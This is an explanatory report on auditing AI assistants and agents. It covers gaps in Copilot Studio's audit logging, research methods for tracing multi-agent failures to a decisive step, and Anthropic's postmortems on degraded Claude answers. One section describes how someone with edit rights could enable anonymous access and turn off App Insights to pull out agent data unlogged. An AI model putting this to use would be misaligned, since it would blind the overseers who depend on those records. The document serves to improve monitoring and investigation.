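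The cause of a file access can be unclear even when no AI assistant is involved. On a Microsoft support forum, a customer reported `FileAccessed` events for files that several users said they had never opened. The person answering could not investigate the servers and referred the customer elsewhere. This is only an anecdote, but an investigator who relied on such an event alone might accuse the wrong person.

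The record can also be incomplete when an assistant answers from a search index that already holds a copy of the text, because the original file store may have no read to record. The index then has to keep the record, since it supplied the text.

More complete records can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that an opposing party in a lawsuit could argue that files Copilot had accessed might be relevant, and demand them. The demand could include files that Copilot opened only briefly during a search.

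### Agent changes that left no entry

Even a service that makes a change itself can fail to record it. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents, logs administrative changes to them by default. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reported that four kinds of change were missing from the log.

| Change to the agent | What a missing entry could hide | Datadog's later retests |
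|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Someone has opened the agent to anonymous users | Missing or intermittent again from November 2025 |
| App Insights settings | Someone has turned off the monitoring service that can store conversations | Missing or intermittent again from November 2025 |
| Sharing | Someone has given other staff access | No new gap reported |
| Publishing | Someone has put an altered version into use | No new gap reported |

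An attacker with permission to edit an agent could have combined these changes, allowing anonymous users and turning off App Insights, to extract the agent's data without leaving a record of the conversation. The ordinary Copilot log would have missed it too, because it records an interaction only when the user has signed in. Datadog presents this as a possible attack and doesn't report a real one.

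To test the logging, Datadog's researchers created a new agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two types of event related to Copilot Studio, one for creating the agent and a general one for calls to the service. The researchers waited 24 hours in case other events were delayed, then compared the log with Microsoft's published list of events.

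Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced them, rated them "important" and fixed the logging by early October. Datadog confirmed that all four events now appeared. Microsoft decided that a fifth event on Datadog's list was working as intended and changed its documentation to match. In November Datadog found that two of the four had stopped appearing reliably. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix, due in mid-January, but one event then appeared only some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog maintained in a post on 10 March that the problem persisted.

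Another user's test suggests that at least some entries had the wrong name. In February, sachinajjaplar (2026) reported in *Copilot Studio Auditing*, on Microsoft's community forum, that changing an agent's authentication settings had produced an event for changing its icon. An investigator who searched for authentication changes would miss that entry even though it was in the log. It is unclear whether Datadog encountered the same problem.

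Inconsistent names can also make searches miss events, as they do between rival trace formats. Microsoft lists the App Insights event as `BotAppInsightsUpdate`, while Datadog gives it a name beginning with `BotUpdateOperation-`. Coverage also varies by type of agent. When Topedia tested a related log of administrative actions in February 2026, it found entries only for agents from Copilot Studio.

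### What an investigator can reconstruct

Copilot's audit log contains metadata about interactions, but not the text of the conversations. Suppose a company suspects that an employee used Copilot to get salary figures from a confidential spreadsheet. The table shows how the fields that Microsoft documents apply to that investigation.

| Question | What the audit record can show | What it leaves out |
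|---|---|---|
| Who used Copilot, and where? | User account, time, and program, such as Word or Teams | Whether someone else was using the account |
| What happened to the spreadsheet? | Its name, location and sensitivity label; whether Copilot read or modified it; success or failure | Which cells Copilot used, and whether they reached the answer |
| What did the employee ask? | Identifiers for the prompt and the response | The wording of both |
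| Did someone try to manipulate Copilot? | Warnings about detected jailbreak attempts or hidden instructions in a file | Attempts that the detectors missed |
| What produced the answer? | Model and version, agent, plugins, use of web search | Why Copilot chose that file |

The company could therefore establish that Copilot read the spreadsheet for this employee at 10:14, but not whether she had asked for her colleagues' salaries or for something harmless that led Copilot to the same file. The record has a field for message size, which might have given a rough idea of how much text Copilot returned, but Microsoft doesn't currently use it.

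Soto's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a post for the software company Splunk, gives two reasons for leaving out the text. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information that administrators shouldn't see during routine work. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could also search the logged text for company secrets. Microsoft also keeps email subject lines and message bodies out of the audit log. The protection isn't complete, since a file name such as "redundancies March" can itself reveal sensitive information.

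The text of a conversation may still exist outside the audit log. According to Microsoft's *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), prompts go into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Investigators with special permissions can collect them through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for gathering evidence. For a Copilot Studio agent, the audit entry contains an identifier for the conversation's transcript, but if the company has set the transcript's retention period to zero days, there is no transcript to retrieve.

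For interactions before the August 2025 fix, surviving conversation text could fill some of the gaps in the audit logs. If a reply clearly summarises a document but its audit record lists no file, that would be a strong sign of the flaw. An investigator would have to read employees' conversations to find such cases, so a company would need a good reason to look.

Some of Copilot's work may be missing from both places. A moderator wrote in June that App Insights does not show a Copilot Studio agent's intermediate search queries or the sources it discarded (Microsoft, 2026). An investigator who wants to know why an agent overlooked the right document may have to repeat the request in a test environment, where more diagnostic detail is available.

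### Testing a log for completeness

A company can check a log before it needs one by performing known actions and comparing the entries it finds with those it expected. This test checks whether entries reach the log, which choosing the fields they should contain doesn't guarantee. The tester works in a separate copy of the system, gives each test file a unique name and writes down the time of every action. She should perform the actions one at a time, as the reply to sachinajjaplar recommends, so she can tell which action produced which entry.

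She then waits longer than the log's normal delay and matches each action to its entry. Comparing totals isn't enough because, according to Microsoft, one action in Copilot Studio can produce several entries. Ten entries for ten actions could mean that five actions were logged twice and five weren't logged at all. She also has to read each entry's fields, since checking only that an entry exists wouldn't catch a missing file name or an authentication change logged as an icon change.

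The test should cover the various ways people ordinarily use the assistant. The flaw Korman reported affected only some requests, so a tester who asked for every summary in the same words could easily have missed it. Changes that turn off logging or remove authentication should get the most test attempts, since a gap in the record of those changes can hide whatever follows.

The tester also has to repeat the test to catch intermittent faults. If a service drops one entry in ten at random, she needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of catching at least one dropped entry, by the same arithmetic as for sampled traces. She may still miss a fault that appears only under particular conditions if none of her attempts creates those conditions.

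A passing test result can also go out of date. Datadog saw all four events in October, but two were missing by mid-November, so a company that tested only in October would have kept trusting the log after it became incomplete. The company could run a short version of the test every day and raise an alert when an expected entry is missing. To check actions the test doesn't cover, it would still need to compare the assistant's log with the file store's record of actual use.

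## Finding the step that caused a failure: experiments from 2025 and 2026

Failure attribution means finding the action that caused a failure and the component that took it. Even with a complete log, a person may have to check every step against the information the agent had at the time, because the visible error often comes several steps after the mistake that caused it. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can do this work. In the newest tests, the best methods find the exact step in roughly a quarter to a half of failed runs. A diagnosis from a log is therefore a reason to test a component, but rarely enough to justify disconnecting it.

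### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, ICML 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest one counts as the cause. Most later work uses this definition.

In their formal version, several agents take turns, and one acts at each step. The whole run is τ, and Z(τ) is its result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Replacing the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, while leaving all earlier steps alone, produces a new run, τ(i,t). Then:

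Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

The decisive errors are the pairs (i,t) with Δ(i,t) = 1, and the cause is the pair with the smallest t.

Suppose a customer of the online shop bought two lamps for £25 each and returned one. Five agents handle her refund and pay her £50.

| Step | What the agent does | Result of correcting only this step | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Notes that the lamps arrived on Monday, when they arrived on Tuesday | She still gets £50 | 0 |
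| 2. Order agent | Reports the order total, £50, as the price of the returned lamp | She gets £25 | 1 |
| 3. Refund agent | Prepares a £50 refund, although the order page lists two lamps | She gets £25 | 1 |
| 4. Checker | Compares £50 with the order total and releases the payment | It sends the refund back, and she gets £25 | 1 |
| 5. Reply agent | Tells her that £50 is on its way | The £50 has already gone | 0 |

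Steps 2, 3 and 4 are all decisive errors, and under the definition, step 2 counts as the cause because it is the earliest. Choosing the earliest is a convention, though. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) would blame the checker at step 4, because catching such mistakes was its job and the run could still have succeeded up to that point. The shop should fix how the order agent reads prices, and it should also fix the checker's rule so that the next inflated refund doesn't get through.

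The definition is also unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that includes repairing every later mistake, correcting the delivery day at step 1 would also lead to a £25 refund, and that harmless slip would count as the cause of the failure. In the table, the other agents carry on as they otherwise would, which avoids this problem. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the same approach and still picks the earliest decisive error.

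### Who&When: 184 failures and three ways to read a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each a team of agents made to answer a single question. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team whose agents can browse the web and read files. The questions came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of practical research tasks for AI assistants.

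Three experts divided the logs between them. For each failure they named the agent, the step and the reason, and marked whether they were certain. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three methods:

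- The model reads the whole log at once and names the agent and the step.
- The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives that half and decides again, until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six rounds.

The table shows how often each method was right when the model was not given the correct answer to the original question, as would usually be the case in a live system.

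| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the generated teams, all three methods did worse than random guessing at finding the step. The paper's headline accuracy figures are 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. Both average the two kinds of system and include a test in which the model was given the correct answer. They also come from different methods, since reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent and going step by step worked best for finding the step.

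Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. A Magentic-One run has a handful of agents but can last 130 steps. A model can also pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as when the order agent acts at steps 2, 6 and 9 and the model wrongly picks step 9. The web-browsing agent made more of Magentic-One's decisive errors than any other agent, so naming it is a good guess even without understanding the failure.

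The step is also hard to tell apart from the steps around it. Reading the whole log found the exact step in about 4% of Magentic-One failures but came within five steps of it in 43%. That window covers up to 11 steps, which narrows the search usefully in a long log but includes most of a short one. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, exact accuracy fell to almost zero for every method. *DCFA* (2026) still lists poor results on long logs as a weakness of existing methods.

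In a combined method, the model first named an agent from the whole log, then checked only that agent's steps one by one. It found the right step in 12.3% of Magentic-One failures, up from 7.9% for step-by-step checking alone. The combined method used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

Diagnoses that are unreliable individually may be more useful in bulk. All three methods attributed more of the Magentic-One failures to the web-browsing agent than to any other agent, and so did the experts. A shop with a hundred failed refunds could likewise count how many the model attributes to each component, and first examine the one with the most. The agreement with the experts is weak evidence, though, because a model biased toward the web-browsing agent would have produced the same result.

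### Correcting one action and running the rest again

Software can run the experiment described in the definition of a decisive error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, did this to label failures without human experts. For each failed run, they gave a model the full log, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting at the first step, the model wrote a corrected action that fixed the local mistake without giving away the answer, and the agents continued from there. If the agents failed again, the model moved on to the next step. The researchers labeled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error.

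The researchers also planted faults in successful runs. In each run, they corrupted one action at a randomly chosen step and let the agents continue. If the run then failed, they labelled the corrupted step as the cause. The two procedures produced over 2,000 labelled failures from six agent systems working on coding, mathematics and general research tasks.

They used these failures to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to read a log and name the agent and step that caused the failure. Half of the training reward was for the right agent and half was for the step. A guess one step away from the labeled step earned 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away earned 14%, so the model could improve gradually.

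They then tested the model on Who&When. Without being given the correct answers, it found the right step in 20.7% of the 58 Magentic-One failures, up from 3.5% before training. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the large commercial models used as baselines, found it in 19.0%, a difference of only one failure. On the generated teams, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better, at 38.8% against 37.3%. The training clearly improved the small model, but the results don't show that it beats the best large ones.

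AgenTracer uses replay to create training data, and its final model only reads logs. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to test each new diagnosis. Agents often abandon one plan and try another, so DoVer first divides the log into separate attempts. For each attempt, a model picks out a suspected mistake and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. DoVer then restores the state saved just before the suspected step and runs the agents from there three times.

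The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the new instruction but make little or no extra progress. In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file about train passengers, but the agent had already opened the file. DoVer instructed it to open the file again, it did so, and the run still failed.

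Many tests gave no clear answer, often because the agents didn't do what the new instruction asked. On Magentic-One failures from three sets of questions, DoVer validated 15% to 35% of its diagnoses and refuted 14% to 24%. Between 29% and 67% were inconclusive, and the rest were partly validated. Some inconclusive tests revealed that the web-browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page and handled PDF files badly. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer's instructions solved three failures that had been inconclusive.

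DoVer's edits led to success in 17.6% of re-runs on the Who&When questions, 27.5% on a set of easier GAIA questions, and 49% on failures from a separate system that solves maths problems. Two older methods rescued none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. In these methods, a model criticises the final answer and then revises it or lets the agents try one more round. Their failure suggests that when an agent has continued well past a mistake, the correction needs to be made nearer to that mistake.

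Replaying every step can take thousands of re-runs. A run with 120 steps, three possible edits at each step and ten repeats of each edit would need 3,600. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small program to predict which steps are worth replaying. On kinds of run it had not seen in training, its top five choices included 93% of the steps that replay had marked as most influential, compared with 73% for a simpler version. Their replays removed steps instead of correcting them, so the program finds influential steps, which may not be mistakes. For example, removing a correct order lookup would also change the refund.

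### Following an error through the log

*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) traces failures through a graph built from the log, without using replay or language models. An arrow connects two actions if the same agent took them one after the other, if one sent a message that the other received, or if one used data that the other produced. The data arrows show where a value came from, which the tree of an ordinary trace does not.

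AgentTrace starts at the visible error and follows the arrows backwards, collecting every action that might have contributed. In the lamp example, it would start from the reply about £50 and go back through the checker, the refund agent and the order agent to the planner. It then ranks the actions by a score based 70% on their position in the run, 20% on their connections to other actions, and the rest on details such as words that suggest an error or uncertainty.

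Wang tested the program on 550 artificial runs of 8 to 15 actions, each with one planted fault. The program ranked the faulty action first in 94.9% of the runs, while GPT-4, given the same logs, did so in 68.5%. The program took 0.12 seconds per run, compared with 8.3 seconds for GPT-4.

We can probably learn little about real failures from those results. The program was 87.3% accurate using position alone but only 34.5% accurate using connections alone, so the graph contributed much less than one would assume from the score. Wang had also planted 60% of the faults at step 2 or 3. The program still found 92.7% of the faults planted at step 7 or later, so it does more than favour early steps, but it may depend on the layout of the artificial runs. Wang replies that early planning mistakes do more damage in real systems too, but that isn't true everywhere. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues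 (2026) collected 486 failures from customer-service and coding agents, and the decisive error often came in the middle of the run or later.

Qi and colleagues also measured how many mistakes in a failed run did not cause the failure. In 50 failed runs from earlier collections, annotators found 381 mistakes, 50 of which were the labelled causes. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, and 7% had no effect. The remaining 31% lasted until the end of the run, which makes them hard to tell apart from the cause.

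Their method, TrajDebug, therefore follows each mistake from where it starts to what it finally affects:

1. A language model checks each step. It sees the current step in full and shorter summaries of earlier ones, so a long log still fits.
2. It records a mistake only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction or fact that the statement contradicts.
3. It groups mistakes that contradict the same thing. The wrong refund of £50, for instance, would count as one mistake that begins at step 2.
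4. It checks whether the agents later corrected the mistake and whether it left a lasting effect. This could be an irreversible action, an error in the final result, or a repair that used up more than half the run.
5. It drops mistakes that had no lasting effect, such as the wrong delivery day, and chooses the cause from those that remain.

AgentRx also collects suspicious steps before choosing among them. It flags steps that break an explicit rule of the task or a tool's required format, then uses a language model to pick the decisive one. It does not track what happened to each mistake afterwards.

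### Accuracy in 2026

Qi and colleagues compared these methods on the same failures, giving each method only the failed run. TrajDebug and AgentRx both used the model Qwen3-235B, so comparing their results with the column for that model alone shows how much each method added. The last column gives the best result from seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, that simply read the log and named a step.

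| Failed runs | Average steps | Qwen3 alone | AgentRx | TrajDebug | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams (126) | 9 | 42.1% | 41.3% | 48.4% | 46.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One (58) | 52 | 17.2% | 25.9% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| Customer service (400) | 29 | 42.8% | 36.3% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Coding (86) | 120 | 17.4% | 5.8% | 24.4% | 17.4% |

TrajDebug improved on Qwen3 alone in every row. Across seven sets of failures, including three not shown here, it averaged 34.1%, compared with 25.7% for Qwen3 alone and 31.3% for the best of the other models. But on customer service it beat the best model by one run out of 400, and on the Magentic-One failures both AgentRx and Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its lead on coding was six runs out of 86. Qi and colleagues ran AgentRx themselves, and it might do better with another model or with settings chosen by its developers.

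Most of the progress on Who&When since 2025 seems to come from newer models and better instructions. When GPT-4o wasn't given the task's correct answer, its best method found the right step in 16.6% of failures from the generated teams and 8.8% of those from Magentic-One. The best models in 2026 find it in 46.8% and 27.6% just by reading the log. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the experts' guidelines, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Magentic-One failures from 6% to 24% in a test where it was given the answer. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of its labels.

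*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) starts from the failed software test to find where a coding agent went wrong. The program first asks a model which phase of the agent's work the test error points to. Tool output makes up about three-quarters of the agent's logs, so the program hides any that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception". A model investigating the failure then reads the shortened log and can reopen anything hidden.

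TrajAudit found the exact step that caused the failure in 52.0% of 102 failed runs, which averaged 52 steps. The best of five earlier methods found it in 30.4%. TrajAudit came within three steps in 65.7% of the runs, but its written explanation matched the experts' in only 52.9%, so an engineer should check the explanation even when the step is about right. These results are not comparable with TrajDebug's 24.4% on coding runs, because TrajAudit is also given the test and its error message, and its runs were less than half as long on average.

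TrajAudit did slightly worse, at 49.0%, when it was also given a correct solution to the coding task. Wang, Xie and Huo suggest that the solution led the model to focus on the final code changes rather than on earlier mistakes in planning. An investigator who already knows the right answer could make the same error.

### Why one successful replay proves little

A corrected run may succeed because the correction removed the cause of the failure, or because the agent would have succeeded on a second try anyway. The second explanation is a serious possibility because agents' results vary so much from run to run.

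Suppose an investigator's suspicions about a step are right 25% of the time. When she is right, replaying the run with that step corrected succeeds 90% of the time. When she is wrong, the replay still succeeds 40% of the time, because the agent succeeds that often without any correction. Out of 1,000 suspicions, the 250 correct ones produce 225 successful replays and the 750 wrong ones produce 300. After one successful replay, the chance that she has found the cause is therefore 225 out of 525, or 43%.

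Requiring two successes out of three, as DoVer does, raises the chance that she was right to only 48%, because a wrong suspicion passes that test 35% of the time and wrong suspicions are three times as common as right ones. The result depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds without a correction. If an uncorrected re-run succeeded only 2% of the time, one successful replay would raise the chance that she was right to 94%.

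She can measure this by re-running the uncorrected action from the same saved point. If 9 of 10 corrected runs succeed but only 4 of 10 uncorrected runs do, a gap that large in favour of the correction would appear by luck in about one in 35 comparisons. With 18 of 20 against 8 of 20, it would appear in about one in 900. She can test a line in the agent's standing instructions the same way, by removing it and running the agent again, as Anthropic's engineers did when looking for the cause of worse answers.

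DoVer's main results include no re-runs without a correction, so some of its successes may be due to luck. The two older methods that rescued no runs don't rule this out, because neither restarted the agents from an earlier step. Luck may also have affected a test in which Qi and colleagues gave agents TrajDebug's diagnosis and let them retry their failed tasks. Average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9%, but if a fifth of the failures would have succeeded on a plain retry, retrying alone would have raised it to about 82%. A simpler diagnosis, from a model that just read the log, raised it to 87.3%, so most of the benefit did not depend on TrajDebug's greater accuracy.

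A replay that succeeds by luck can also make an earlier step look like the cause. AgenTracer's published procedure runs each correction once and stops at the first success. Suppose the real cause is at step 10 and a replay from any earlier step has a 20% chance of succeeding by luck. The procedure then has an 87% chance (1 − 0.8⁹) of labeling one of the first nine steps as the cause. If the chance of a lucky success is 5%, the chance of a wrong label is still 37%. Repeating each replay would reduce the problem but multiply the computation required.

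Experiments with planted faults need a similar comparison, since a run may fail for reasons unrelated to the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a set of 275 runs across five agent systems that pairs runs containing a known fault with fault-free runs on the same input. The fault-free runs also show how often a diagnostic method reports a fault that isn't there.

### Failures with several causes, and disputed labels

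The definition assumes that correcting one step is enough to make the run succeed. Suppose the order agent wrongly reports £50 for the lamp and the refund agent also sends the money to the wrong card. Correcting only one of these mistakes still leaves the refund wrong. Δ is therefore 0 for both steps, and the run has no decisive error even though both mistakes contributed to the failure.

If no single correction would have prevented the failure, an investigator can correct two steps in the same replay. A 50-step run has 1,225 pairs of steps, so she would have to start with the pairs that already look suspicious. It is easier to handle a failure that any one of several corrections would have prevented. Ma and colleagues found that different edits could each rescue the same run, and a list of those edits is more useful to an operator than an argument over which one is the cause.

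Most published accuracy figures leave out failures with several possible causes, which are harder to diagnose. Wang, Xie and Huo kept only runs in which exactly one software test failed, because several failing tests might have several causes. This removed 262 of their last 364 candidates. AgentTrace's test runs each contained one planted fault, yet 12 of its 28 misses involved more than one plausible cause. Real incidents are probably harder to diagnose than the runs in these collections.

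Human experts can also disagree about the right label. Ma and colleagues re-examined the 29 GAIA failures from Magentic-One in Who&When and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. They found no clear error at the labelled step in seven of those 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent mistakes may be problems with the labels.

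Newer collections have more consistent labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, Qi and colleagues' annotators scored 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.67 on the longer coding runs. TrajAudit's two annotators scored 0.78. People can still agree on the wrong step, so Wang, Xie and Huo tested 30 of their labels by correcting the labelled step and letting the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded, which is unlikely to be luck unless the agents would nearly always have succeeded on a second try. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove each labelled step was the only cause. It also doesn't rule out that an earlier correction would have worked.

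### Replaying actions that cannot be undone

Replay is risky when an agent's tools affect the outside world. If the shop replays the lamp refund with the real payment tool, it pays the customer again. The investigator needs a test copy of the system or a layer that stops the agent's requests from reaching the real tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) places software between the agent and its tools. This software records each call and can change the result the agent receives. The shop could use a similar layer to return the results it recorded during the original run.

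This works only while the agent makes the same requests as before. The log contains the payment provider's response to a £50 refund, but in the corrected run the agent requests £25, and the log has no response to that. A simulated provider could supply one, but if it accepts a refund that the real provider would refuse, the investigator may wrongly conclude that a correction works.

The agent also needs the information it had at the time. If the order database now shows that the customer has received £50, the agent may refuse to refund her at all in the corrected run. Ma and colleagues found that the published logs from Who&When, which contain only the agents' messages, were not enough for replay. They had to run the tasks again and save the system's state at every step, and adding the ability to save it took considerable engineering work.

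The shop would therefore need to save the memory, the relevant database entries and the tool results at each step, before anything goes wrong. It can restore all of these in a test copy, but the customer may have already read the reply and spent the £50, which the shop can't undo. If a failure depended on how she answered, the investigator can only work from the log or make up her replies.

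## Tracing worse answers to their causes: Anthropic's two postmortems

An investigator can only replay a run that she knows has failed. Sometimes an operator has only complaints that a service has got worse, while other users say it works as well as ever. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice investigated such complaints and published a postmortem, a report on what went wrong and why. Each time it found three overlapping causes, all in the software around the model.

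### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon and Nvidia and on Google's TPU chips. Other companies' programs can reach the models through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. The reports looked like ordinary variation until late August, when they became frequent enough for Anthropic to investigate.

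| Fault | Start | What it affected | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix on 4 September, complete everywhere by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (the report gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from 4 September, one model at a time |

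The routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for requests of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Those servers gave worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why in its report. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the long-request servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. Undoing the change would probably have reduced the harm but not ended it, because the routing error had begun more than three weeks earlier.

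The percentages understate how many people were affected. About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got none, and their conflicting reports would both be accurate. On Bedrock, the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18%.

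A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

### How a model picks its next token

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program then discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest, in proportion to their probabilities. Top-k selection keeps the k most likely tokens. Suppose k is 2 and a model that has written "Your refund will arrive within five" has four possible next tokens.

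| Next token | Model's probability | Chance after correct top-k | Chance if top-k loses "days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| days | 80% | 87% | 0% |
| hours | 12% | 13% | 63% |
| weeks | 7% | 0% | 37% |
| kettles | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column the model has calculated the right probabilities, but the customer will still get a wrong or unlikely answer.

Anthropic sets the cutoff with a method called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99% or 99.9%. In the example, a 99% threshold would keep "days", "hours" and "weeks". The program first has to find the most likely tokens, which is slow when there are many thousands to choose from and the calculation runs across dozens of chips. So Anthropic used approximate top-k, a faster operation that may make mistakes among the least likely tokens. These mistakes hardly matter if they only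 affect whether an unlikely token such as "kettles" stays on the list.

### The workaround that hid a deeper fault

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the program should always choose the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

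By August 2025, Anthropic had found what looked like the cause. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified example, one step records the probability of "days" as 0.8010 and another rounds it to 0.8008. A program that keeps only tokens that reach the maximum of 0.8010 would then discard "days", the most likely token.

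On 26 August Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed this mismatch. The rewrite also removed the December workaround, because the engineers believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had been accidentally masking a separate fault in approximate top-k. For some models and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), approximate top-k returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token.

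The engineers explained the December problem correctly but didn't know that the workaround also had another effect. They could have looked for this by removing only the workaround in a test system and comparing the chosen tokens with those from an exact calculation. The test would have needed to cover every model and batch size in live use, since the fault appeared only in some combinations. Deploying the rewrite and the removal together also made it harder to tell which had caused a bad answer.

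The fault was hard to catch because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually isolated a short piece of code that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. Users then reported problems with Opus 3 that were consistent with the same fault, so Anthropic rolled it back there on 12 September. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault on that model.

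To fix the problem permanently, Anthropic switched to exact top-k and ran some further operations at 32-bit precision. Exact top-k had once been too slow, but the engineers found during the investigation that it no longer was, and they accepted a small loss of efficiency. They also worked with the compiler's developers on the fault itself. The fix changed which tokens near the cutoff were kept, so Anthropic warned that a few users might need to adjust their top-p setting.

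### Why tests and privacy controls slowed the diagnosis

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group of users. These checks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. If a coding agent writes a syntax error, sees the program fail and corrects it, a benchmark may record a success even though the user had to wait longer.

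A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect in an average score. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of a 500-question benchmark correctly. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and Claude fails all of them, the score falls by about 0.6 points, while chance can move it by 3.5 points in either direction. If the benchmark ran on a separate test system, the score would not fall, because the questions would never pass through the faulty routing. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems and said it had developed tests that better distinguish working from broken software.

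Anthropic's internal controls also limit when engineers can read users' conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledges that these controls protected users' privacy but kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. It promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening that protection.

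Much of the diagnosis doesn't require reading anyone's messages. A program could count Thai characters in answers to English questions and report only the total for each type of server. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. For the routing error, the length of a request and the type of server that handled it are enough to show that it went to the wrong place. Reading conversations matters more when a user complains that Claude misunderstood something, and she can help by submitting the example herself.

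### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its harness gives a Claude model standing instructions, called the system prompt, and access to a programmer's files and tools. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three changes in this harness. The changes also affected two related products, but not the API. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models had not caused the problems.

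| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Clearing of earlier reasoning, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

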